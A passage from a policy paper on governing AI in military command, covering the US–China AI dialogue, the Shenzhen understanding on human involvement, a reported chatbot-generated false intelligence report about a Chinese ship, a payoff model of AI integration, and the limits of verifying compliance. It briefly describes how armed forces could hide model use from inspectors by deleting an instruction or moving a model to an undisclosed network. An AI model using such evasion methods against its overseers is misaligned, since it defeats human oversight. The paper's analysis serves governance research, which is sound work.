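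Company reports would miss many military incidents. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not have reported a bad answer in a command post. The armed force would have to admit the error to its political leaders, who would then decide whether to tell a rival. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts depends on how the governments protect sensitive information. That information is hardest to protect in military incidents, because a frank report might reveal which networks use a model and what intelligence it can read.

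Sisson's one firm suggestion about urgency is that both countries' leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. For less serious incidents, the public does not know who would take the call, how soon a government must make it, or what the other side should do with the warning.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to share much. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would settle for a conversation about how each country sees the risks. That would be useful, but it could go on for years without officials agreeing on what counts as an incident.

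### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Shortly before leaving for China, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the governments were still establishing the warning channel. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he expected them to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen.

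It is unclear whether the session due by November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, but press accounts of that day mention no separate session of the dialogue. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised session, or officials may have met without announcing it.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

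The first version covers any military decision an AI system makes, however small, while the other two cover only major ones. All three are weaker than human control, since a person can be involved in a decision without having the time or information to judge it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The best available source is therefore a television interview, which is a poor guide to the terms of an agreement.

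China's published account is more general. According to Rediff (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This was one leader's proposal about AI as a whole, and it did not mention military operations. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and plans for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

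The two accounts are compatible. Xi may have accepted Bessent's wording in private while Chinese officials published only the familiar phrase. Or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific commitment. He sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting, so he is a well-placed witness, but he was also presenting the agreement as one of the trip's major achievements. Chinese confirmation of the word "military" would settle much of the doubt.

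The understanding places no limit on how fast either country adopts military AI. Bessent said it had nothing to do with the race for AI supremacy, and the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met. At the end of the month, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They had also yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

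### Three cases

Suppose a commander sends a drone into a valley with orders to destroy any tank it finds, and the drone chooses one and attacks. Under Bessent's first version, a human should be involved because the drone made a military decision. The commander's government would answer that the commander was involved by launching it. Under his other versions, the drone could attack without anyone's involvement, because destroying one tank is hardly a major military action. The understanding clearly prohibits only much rarer events, such as a defence system firing a salvo at a rival's fleet with no order from anyone.

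In the second case, software ranks 200 targets and an officer approves each within seconds. This is not far from practice. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets in Iran. Because a human approves each target, the officer complies with every version of Bessent's wording. The later versions may require even less. They concern the launch of a major operation, and a president who orders a war has already made that decision. On this reading, none of the strikes that follow would need a human's approval.

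Suppose that a language model writes an intelligence summary with a false claim in it, and a general reads the summary, believes the claim, considers the options and orders an attack. A human was fully involved in the decision. The model made no military decision, and the understanding does not apply to the error that caused the attack.

China's phrase could cover the second case if Beijing defined human control as having enough time and knowledge to reject a recommendation. It would still be hard to apply to the third, because the general had complete control over the decision and no reason to doubt the evidence.

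Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He says the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries, and the US military wants much the same from Maven. An army trying to decide faster has a reason to interpret "involved" loosely.

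Liao also complained that few concrete scenarios yet showed how an AI error could start a war, though American reporters had published such a scenario two months earlier.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) gave the original account in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published on 18 September.

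Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* relays that the error arose when an analyst in special operations asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military planes were already in the air, and armed personnel were to board the ship.

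Officials called off the operation after they found that the chatbot had misidentified the material. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. An analyst who says an answer came from a chatbot invites questions about it. Once the same answer is in the standard format, readers may assume that someone has checked the sources. Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the US government use different AI tools and safety standards, and that no single standard exists for verifying the tools' output.

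The evidence for the episode is moderate. According to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*, CNN relied on four anonymous sources familiar with the incident, and its account is detailed enough for an official to deny. But CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying or where it was bound, and it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. US Central Command did not immediately respond to questions, and the Pentagon issued no statement.

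Many outlets carried the story, but they add little to its credibility because it still depends on the same four people. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) and the Indian reports relay CNN, and Lonergan's later article mentions the near miss as if it were established. A published Pentagon inquiry, or reporting from a second newsroom with its own sources, would make the account much stronger.

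It is less certain that the report almost started a war than that it existed. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding at sea during a war would have been more dangerous than that inspection, though China might still have responded only with a protest. The *Yinhe* case also shows that analysts could make this kind of mistake long before they had chatbots. AI makes it easier to produce a polished false report quickly, and perhaps to send it out before a colleague checks the manifest.

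If CNN's account is right, humans were involved at every stage, from the analyst to the officials who stopped the operation, so the Shenzhen understanding would have changed nothing. The boarding was prevented because somebody checked the claim about the cargo.

The incident channel might have helped if troops had already boarded the ship. An American official could then have told Beijing that the intelligence was wrong and that the troops were leaving. Before that point, Washington would have had little reason to call, because it did not yet know that it had made a mistake, and a warning would have revealed that American agencies were collecting intelligence on the ship.

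### What the unofficial experts propose

Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have convened American and Chinese specialists to discuss AI and national security. Because the talks are unofficial, participants can try out wording that a diplomat could not propose without committing a government. Two participants, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, set out an American and a Chinese view in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), shortly before the September summit.

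Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might be unable to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Jiang proposes red lines against AI that, on its own, decides to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

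These proposals are more precise than anything the two governments have published because they name the targets and the decision that a human must make. But they mostly concern machines that act alone, so they would not cover a human who orders a cyberattack after reading a false AI-written summary.

Jiang's request for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" is more useful for command software. He fears that both countries will use the same phrase to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. A definition that required a minimum review time, or access to the evidence behind a recommendation, could settle whether a two-second approval counts as meaningful control. This would probably be the hardest of his proposals to negotiate, because each army would have to compare the definition with how its own headquarters work.

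He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The existing military hotline has a discouraging record. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. She writes that junior Chinese officers have little freedom to act and that nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. A hotline with that delay would be useless in an automated cyber exchange that escalates within minutes, though it might be tolerable in a slower dispute,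 such as one over a ship that troops have already searched.

AsiaOne also reports that the arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry handles AI, along with nuclear weapons and missiles, while in Washington several agencies share the subject. Those agencies would therefore need to agree on an American proposal on command software before it reached China. Neither government had publicly endorsed the experts' proposals when they appeared, although their work helps inform official discussions.

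### Confidence-building measures and their limits

In War on the Rocks, Lonergan describes the September arrangements as voluntary confidence-building measures and argues that critics should not judge them as arms control. The arrangements restrict neither country's AI and provide no means of verification or enforcement.

She doubts that real arms control is achievable. Governments would find it very hard to detect cheating with a technology that has so many civilian uses, and they don't want to disclose what their systems can do. They also don't know how large the military advantages of AI will be, so they are reluctant to give any up. But neither country wants a software error to start a war, and she thinks this shared interest is enough for a more modest arrangement.

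Her precedents come from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two countries agreed to establish Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 the centers' role was extended to crises involving computer networks. Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

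That history supports starting with a channel whose narrow purpose governments can widen later. They may need to be patient, since 24 years passed between the hotline and the centres.

Lonergan also cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies tried to reduce the danger of maritime crises. The comparison with AI is weaker here. A captain can see when a foreign destroyer comes too close and describe the manoeuvre to the other navy afterwards, but nobody outside a headquarters can see that an officer approved a target without reading the evidence. A similar AI agreement would therefore depend almost entirely on what each side chose to disclose.

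She acknowledges that such measures have weaknesses. Governments can abandon them easily, as Russia did in 2023 when it announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. The measures are also unlikely to deter a government that wants a war. Negotiations can become an end in themselves and distract officials from practical security benefits. The US–China dialogue risks this, because its only public deadline so far was for another exchange of views.

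Another benefit, according to Lonergan, is that a departure from agreed behaviour can serve as an early warning of trouble. This works only if the other side can recognise the departure. Russia's withdrawal was visible because the Vienna Document specified what information was due. Neither China nor the United States could tell whether an operation by the other had breached the Shenzhen understanding, because almost any operation involves a human somewhere.

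A narrower measure could avoid some of these problems. Each government could tell the other how its analysts must check an AI-written report before forces act on it, for example by comparing the claim with the original manifest. Neither would have to reveal a particular report or the intelligence behind it. Bessent had already listed best practices for keeping human judgement in command among the topics he expected the dialogue to cover, so either side could raise the subject without a new mandate. Neither government could verify the other's answer, but each would at least learn whether the other had a rule.

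## Explanations for the omission, tested against the cases

By the American account, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions, but the agreement did not cover the software that advises those humans. European legislators, summit diplomats and AI scientists left similar gaps in their texts. There are six plausible explanations: the forum lacked a mandate, inclusion would have cost signatures, each state feared losing an advantage, nobody could check compliance, secrecy prevented discussion, or the subject was too hard to define. Several of these can be true at once, but each implies that rules should appear under some conditions and not others, so the cases can provide evidence against it.

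### Mandate and signatures

If a missing mandate fully explained the omission, negotiators would close the gap wherever they were free to discuss armed forces. This explanation works best in Europe, where the Council of Europe's founding Statute excludes national defence and the EU treaties leave national security to member states. In *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, Csernatoni (2024) reports this justification for the AI Act's exclusion of military AI but finds it increasingly weak because the technology's effects cross borders and EU states already coordinate on defence through the European Defence Fund.

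At the United Nations, the Scientific Panel's mandate also needs explaining. Governments limited the panel to civilian AI when they negotiated its creation, so they could have made its mandate wider.

Limited mandates do not fully explain the omission. REAIM is the best test, because its mandate covers every military use of AI. The mandate helped, since REAIM's texts cover command software in general terms, but most governments at the A Coruña meeting, including the American and Chinese ones, did not sign the most concrete text. Anthropic and the Pentagon could also have written any limit into their contract, and two presidents can discuss any subject, but neither pair is known to have agreed on a limit for software that ranks targets.

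If drafters left open who governs AI in military command because they feared losing signatures, support should have fallen as agreements required more of armed forces, and it mostly did. REAIM's endorsements fell from about 60 to 35 as its principles became more specific. No nuclear-armed state backed the broad UN resolution on nuclear command, though two had accepted a narrower pledge.

However, military content doesn't always reduce support. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI, which mainly asked governments for their views, won far more support than the Russian draft that excluded the subject. Governments seem to object more to being asked to change something than to the topic, but we can't tell from the number of signatures why they refuse the change.

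### The advantage of going first

The usual explanation is that each state fears a rival will exploit its restraint. In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister called this a prisoner's dilemma. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance raising a similar concern. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

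A small model shows when this fear should prevent restraint. Two states each choose whether to integrate general-purpose AI into military command or to restrict it. If both restrict, each gets 3 points. If only one integrates, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both integrate, each gets 2. Each state that integrates also creates a risk of accidents, which lowers both states' scores by *d* points. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order and the gaps between them matter.

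| Choices | Payoffs | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One integrates | 4 − *d* for it, 1 − *d* for the other | 3.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and −0.5 |
| Both integrate | 2 − 2*d* each | 1 each | −1 each |

A state gains 1 point by integrating, whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), but it also loses *d*. Each state therefore integrates if *d* is below 1 and restricts if it is above 1.

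At *d* = 0.5, a state whose rival holds back gets 3.5 by integrating AI and 3 by holding back. If the rival integrates, the state gets 1 by integrating and 0.5 by holding back. Both therefore integrate and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. A promise to hold back would not help, because each would gain by breaking it. At *d* = 1.5, holding back is better whether the rival holds back (3 against 2.5) or integrates (−0.5 against −1). Each state would restrict AI without an agreement, so it gives up nothing by promising to do so, and no inspectors are needed.

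This fits the pattern of the pledges fairly well. A machine that launched nuclear weapons by mistake could destroy the country that built it, and a state whose submarines would survive a first strike gains little from automating the order. Decision support makes work much faster and greatly reduces the staff needed, and the state that uses it often does not suffer the worst of its mistakes. The children killed in Minab, for example, were Iranian. In the model, a state considers only the harm its own accidents would do to itself, so the *d* points it inflicts on its rival do not affect its choice.

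This explanation fits states in a weak position less well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that every nuclear power would keep to a red line on automated launch. It cites the Soviet "dead hand", a system designed to allow retaliation even after an attack had killed the country's leaders, and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. For such a state, integration might be worth 2 or 3 extra points instead of 1, in which case a *d* of 1.5 would no longer deter it.

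The model also explains states' conduct better than it explains the texts they endorse. The United States endorsed two REAIM documents that covered decision support while the Pentagon was expanding Maven. It could do so because the documents were non-binding and put almost no constraint on it. Fear of losing an advantage can explain why no major power accepted a limit, but not why so many declarations lack even a sentence on the subject that would not constrain anyone.

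### Disagreement about the danger

The model's most important assumption is that both governments agree on *d*. Suppose a confident government puts it at 0.5 and a cautious one puts it at 1.5. The confident government integrates while the cautious one holds back, which leaves the cautious one with −0.5 by its own estimate. The cautious government would gladly sign a treaty that gave both sides 3. But if the confident government expects its rival to hold back anyway, it expects 3.5 without a treaty and has no reason to sign. Two confident governments would both gain from an enforceable agreement, since it would raise each from 1 to 3. Disagreement about the danger can therefore obstruct a treaty more than shared complacency does.

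Nuclear history offers some support for this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. One contrasts the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. That work concludes that a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean.

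*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) covers the most advanced AI in general. It argues that states accepted unprecedented nuclear inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, and cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Command software has not caused a comparable shared fear. Neither government has said that the false report about a Chinese ship changed its estimate of the danger.

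The model also assumes that the states are identical, know all the payoffs and choose only once between full integration and none. It assumes that two integrated armies are worse off than two restrained ones even without accidents (2 points against 3), perhaps because each has to decide faster. A government that thinks better targeting software spares civilians would dispute the payoff of 2 for joint integration. If it put that payoff above 3, it would see no dilemma at low values of *d*.

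With some payoffs, making the models more reliable can leave both states worse off. If engineers reduced *d* from 1.5 to 0.5, both states would switch from restricting to integrating, and each state's payoff would fall from 3 points to 1. Hatz describes a similar result in a study of technology races, where investment in safety can increase risk by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner.

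A small change to the payoffs turns the dilemma into a problem of trust. Suppose the state left behind gets 0 instead of 1, before accident costs. At *d* = 1.5, restraint is still the best reply to restraint, but a state whose rival integrates now gets −1 by following and −1.5 by holding back. Each state restricts only if it trusts the other to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a similar debate about superintelligence, in which some researchers argue that the race is a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. If the race to integrate command software is also a trust dilemma, the US–China talks could achieve more than they could under the original payoffs, because credible reassurance would be enough to make restraint worthwhile.

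Real governments also make this choice repeatedly and can respond if they notice a rival breaking its word. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an AI race in which keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each side and winning might be worth 2. If the other side detects a breach quickly, the first to cheat has about an even chance of winning. Assuming losing is worth nothing, cheating then has an expected value of about 1, no more than keeping the agreement, even before counting the risk of catastrophe. If slow detection raised the chance of winning to 90 percent, the expected value of cheating would be 1.8.

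### What an inspector would need to see

Difficulty in verification cannot be the whole cause, because governments have made promises that others cannot check, including the nuclear pledge and the Shenzhen understanding. Anthropic also gave up its Pentagon business over two limits that it had no way of monitoring. Difficulty in verification may still explain the lack of a binding limit on command software, since a government that gives up something valuable has more reason to worry about others cheating.

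The limited nuclear test ban is a clear example of verification problems causing an omission. In 1963 negotiations over a complete ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Underground tests required intrusive inspection because seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). No negotiators are known to have proposed a limit on command software and then dropped it because inspectors could not check it.

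States would have had good reason to worry about verification. Suppose two states agreed that language models could summarise intelligence but not rank targets. An inspector visiting a headquarters would find the same model file whether or not officers used it for ranking, because the difference might be a single written instruction. Staff could delete that instruction before the visit and restore it afterwards, or copy the model to a network the inspector did not know about. To rule out such evasion, the inspector would have to read the system's logs, which show what the army knows, how it knows it and what it plans to attack.

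*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares verifying limits on military AI with verifying a 1987 missile treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell them apart. No equivalent measurement exists for AI. Fujimoto and Benz write that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, so even an inspector with full access to the model could not certify that it was safe.

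*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) offers a general theory of why some technologies are easier to control. It examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and considers whether outsiders can tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply it is integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the economy. Battleships were common but easy to recognise, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. The same plant can produce fuel for a power station and material for a bomb, but nuclear plants are fairly isolated, so an inspector learns little about the rest of the armed forces.

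Technologies that fail on both counts fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where agreements almost never emerge because checking compliance requires access so close that it reveals too much. They expect AI to end up there. This is an extrapolation, since AI was not among the 24 technologies, but a language model used in both hospitals and targeting cells fits the description well. Their theory concerns limits on weapons, so an unverified pledge that restricts nobody does not refute it.

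### What verification researchers propose

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns the large computing centres that train the leading models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. It suggests that states could restrict frontier models specialised for military purposes by limiting the data used, such as data about weapons, but adds that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications.

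That caveat matters a great deal for command software because Baker and colleagues mainly consider activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. A headquarters that only runs a finished model needs far fewer. They think whistleblowers and interviews would be unreliable at that smaller scale, because so few people would need to know about the work. Chip features and network devices might still work, but much of that technology is unbuilt or untested.

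Small installations are also hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that detecting hidden computers is the first part of enforcement to fail as facilities shrink. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. One catalogue of large data centres, compiled from public sources, located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A server room in a military basement would be much harder to spot than those data centres.

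A more promising tool for command software is a digital certificate showing which model produced a particular output. A protected area of the computer would issue it, and an outside party could check it. *Beyond Training* (2026) says AI providers could supply these certificates within two or three years if regulators required them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says a related technique for certifying work on AI chips still needs research before regulators could rely on it. A certificate could show a general which model wrote a brief, but not whether the brief was correct. It also could not reveal briefs written on a computer outside the scheme.

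Two proposals deal with armed forces more directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests inspecting military factories for powerful new weapons. It rates this as highly feasible within two to four years, though with political will and loss of privacy as large barriers. Inspections would help little with a planning tool, which needs no factory. Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring and limiting the computing power used for military AI while leaving civilian AI alone. Their proposal relies on an untested hypothesis that computing power predicts risk better in military systems than in general ones. It also fits poorly with Maven, whose language models came from companies that had trained them mainly for civilian customers.

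Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of technology. States would watch for the effects of forbidden actions, so they would not need to inspect anyone's software. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage is done. Decision support poses a further problem, because outsiders can see that a missile hit a school but not whether software or a clerk put the school on the target list.

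### Secrecy and definition

Secrecy has not stopped governments from discussing AI in military command. They have endorsed REAIM texts on the subject, and the Pentagon demonstrates Maven in public. Anthropic and the Pentagon argued for months over specific uses on classified networks. Governments do keep error rates, intelligence sources and network designs secret, but a general rule about testing need not include any of them.

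Secrecy does more harm once states try to check each other's compliance. Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears espionage releases less data, its rival becomes more suspicious and asks for more access, and the request increases the fear of espionage. Better AI makes this worse by letting analysts infer more from harmless-looking records. Daley proposes monitoring systems that separate proof of compliance from other information, but admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

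Secrecy may also impair decision-making inside governments. Hatz cites a study of early nuclear policy which found that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's deliberations. A diplomat drafting a declaration on AI may not know which models her own country's army uses, or for what purposes.

If agreements omit the question because its terms are hard to define, negotiators should argue at length over wording and leave the question out if they can't agree. The autonomous weapons talks did involve long arguments, since delegates needed more than a decade to agree on a description. But governments often sign texts with undefined terms. Nobody has settled what "human control" means or which military operations are "major", and that vagueness probably made it easier to agree.

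Some of the difficulty over definitions also comes from fear of losing an advantage. According to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*, which summarises an article by the legal scholar Mark Tsagas, states worry that a broad definition would restrict their armies on the battlefield. That worry gives a government good reason to keep finding faults in every draft.

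### Is deferral sound?

The best defence of the omission is that negotiators can sensibly leave a subject for later. The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whatever software the attacker used, so a civilian text that excludes armies does not release them from any duty. Specialist forums have lawyers and officers who understand targeting. Civilian agreements also bring benefits, and an argument over military command could have prevented some of those agreements.

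Waiting can also produce better rules. The 1963 test ban is an encouraging precedent, because it was worth having even though it did not cover underground tests. A group of scientists later spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty drew on their work. Deferral would look reasonable if governments did similar joint research on how officers use language models.

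The strongest reply is that no forum has taken over the work that the others deferred. In 1963, negotiators knew exactly what they had left out, and scientists later worked on it. The drafters at Bletchley, by contrast, referred only to "existing international fora". The autonomous weapons talks exclude most decision support, REAIM has lost the support of the United States, and the First Committee has so far arranged only exchanges of views. Csernatoni called the situation a "regulatory void" in 2024. The forums have been active since then, but her description still applies to software that advises a human.

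Meanwhile, military practice is becoming harder to change as Maven becomes a permanent programme. Recording which model influenced a target list would have been a design choice a few years ago, but requiring it now could mean rebuilding software that officers use in a war. Habits may also settle the meaning of vague duties. If armies approve targets within seconds for years and nobody objects, that may become the accepted meaning of human control.

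The case for deferral is convincing for a single civilian text but much weaker for all of them together. The AI Act could reasonably leave military AI to another text, but when every text does the same, none covers it. Existing law only partly fills this gap, because it clearly governs the attack but not the software behind it.

### The cases compared

In the table, "for" means events went largely as the explanation implies, and "against" means the parties did something it implies they would not do. "Partly" means the evidence is mixed or thin, and a dash means the case does not test the explanation. REAIM and the autonomous weapons talks have separate rows because the evidence from them differs.

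In the table, only two explanations have no case marked "against": the need to win signatures and the fear of losing an advantage. The need for signatures is an incomplete explanation because it does not explain why governments would be unwilling to sign. For the major powers, the most likely reason is fear of losing an advantage. That fear is not needed to explain the European texts, whose drafters kept an existing limit on their powers.

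| Case | Mandate | Signatures | Advantage | Verification | Secrecy | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Against | – | Partly | Against | Against | – |
| European AI law | For | Partly | – | – | Partly | – |
| Summits and risk statements | Partly | Partly | – | Against | Partly | – |
| UN civilian track | For | Partly | Partly | – | – | – |
| REAIM | Against | For | Partly | Against | Against | Against |
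| Autonomous weapons talks | For | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | For |
| Nuclear pledges | Against | For | For | Against | Partly | Partly |
| US–China talks | Against | – | For | Against | Partly | Against |

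## Institutions that could govern AI in military command

If the major powers refuse limits on command software because they fear losing an advantage, a better forum will not change their minds, but it could still help with easier steps, such as warning a rival about an accident or agreeing how to test a model. At least nine institutions could do part of this work. Two of them would first need a decision by the UN General Assembly, because the First Committee has no working group on military AI and the Scientific Panel's mandate is civilian.

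In the table, "main powers" means the United States, China and Russia. The ratings for knowledge are rough judgements about who takes part.

| Institution | Authority over military matters | Main powers | Knowledge of general-purpose models | Power to check compliance | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee working group | Could discuss and recommend | All three | Low | None | Majority to create it, probably consensus within it |
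| CCW expert group | Weapons only | All three | Low to medium | None | Consensus |
| REAIM | Any military use | US and China attended in 2026 but did not sign | Medium | None | Each government decides whether to sign |
| Five nuclear powers | Nuclear forces | All three | Medium | None beyond their own intelligence | Agreement of all five |
| US–China dialogue | Possible, but economic officials lead it | US and China | High, if model testers take part | None | Agreement of both |
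| Network of safety institutes | None | US only | High | None, but can test models that developers supply | Voluntary cooperation |
| UN Scientific Panel with a wider mandate | Could only advise | Members serve as individuals | High | None | General Assembly votes on the mandate |
| NATO | Its own commands and common standards | US only | Medium | Can inspect what it buys | Consensus |
| National legislatures | Their own armed forces | One country each | Low, but can call on experts | High at home, none abroad | Majority |

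The institutions with authority over armed forces mostly lack people who have tested a language model. Diplomats and lawyers do most of the work in Geneva and in the First Committee. REAIM has slightly more technical expertise because companies and researchers attend its summits. The five nuclear powers have experts on their own warning systems but keep most of what those experts know secret.

The case for a First Committee working group is stronger than its "none" for checking compliance suggests. UN groups of this kind usually work by consensus, but an earlier one on cybersecurity still set up a directory in 2024 of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident. A similar list for military AI would include Russia and the smaller nuclear powers, which the US–China channel leaves out. The Secretary-General recommended a dedicated UN process in 2025, so a government that wanted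 one would only need to draft the resolution.

### The safety institutes

The network of safety institutes adopted a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance document in July.

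The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations and lists their priorities as research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It does not mention armed forces. The EU office that belongs to the network also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but the Act's military exclusion probably prevents the office from working on defence.

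The American institute does work with the military. NIST, the US standards agency, houses the institute, which began as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It leads a taskforce that includes experts from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the testing agreements the institute signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements allow tests on classified networks, and developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it signed the agreements.

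According to the release, these tests cover "national security-related capabilities and risks", which mostly means how dangerous a model is. An army choosing planning software needs to know other things, such as how often the model misreads a report and how often officers notice. NIST comes closer to this in a research group it runs with IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. The group studies false information, leaks and flawed reasoning, and NIST says it aims to enable "confident, effective use of large language models for intelligence analysis". Such research might have helped the analyst whose chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. But it covers language models in general, so a commander could not treat it as certification that a particular model is fit for a targeting cell.

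The institute has also become a less useful partner for other countries. In June 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. Closer ties to security officials could give the institute more say over military software, but they would also make it harder to share results with Kenya or Singapore, let alone China.

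### NATO and other alliances

Unlike the global forums, NATO can make rules for command software that it owns. It bought Maven for its European headquarters, so it can write conditions into the contract. For example, it could require Palantir to report every change of language model and pay for a new test each time.

NATO's members already committed to six principles for responsible use of AI in the alliance's 2021 AI strategy, including reliability, explainability and traceability. In 2024, NATO revised the strategy and called for shared testing arrangements. It has also long written standardisation agreements, which members adopt so that their equipment works together. Such an agreement would suit a standard for recording which AI model produced a recommendation.

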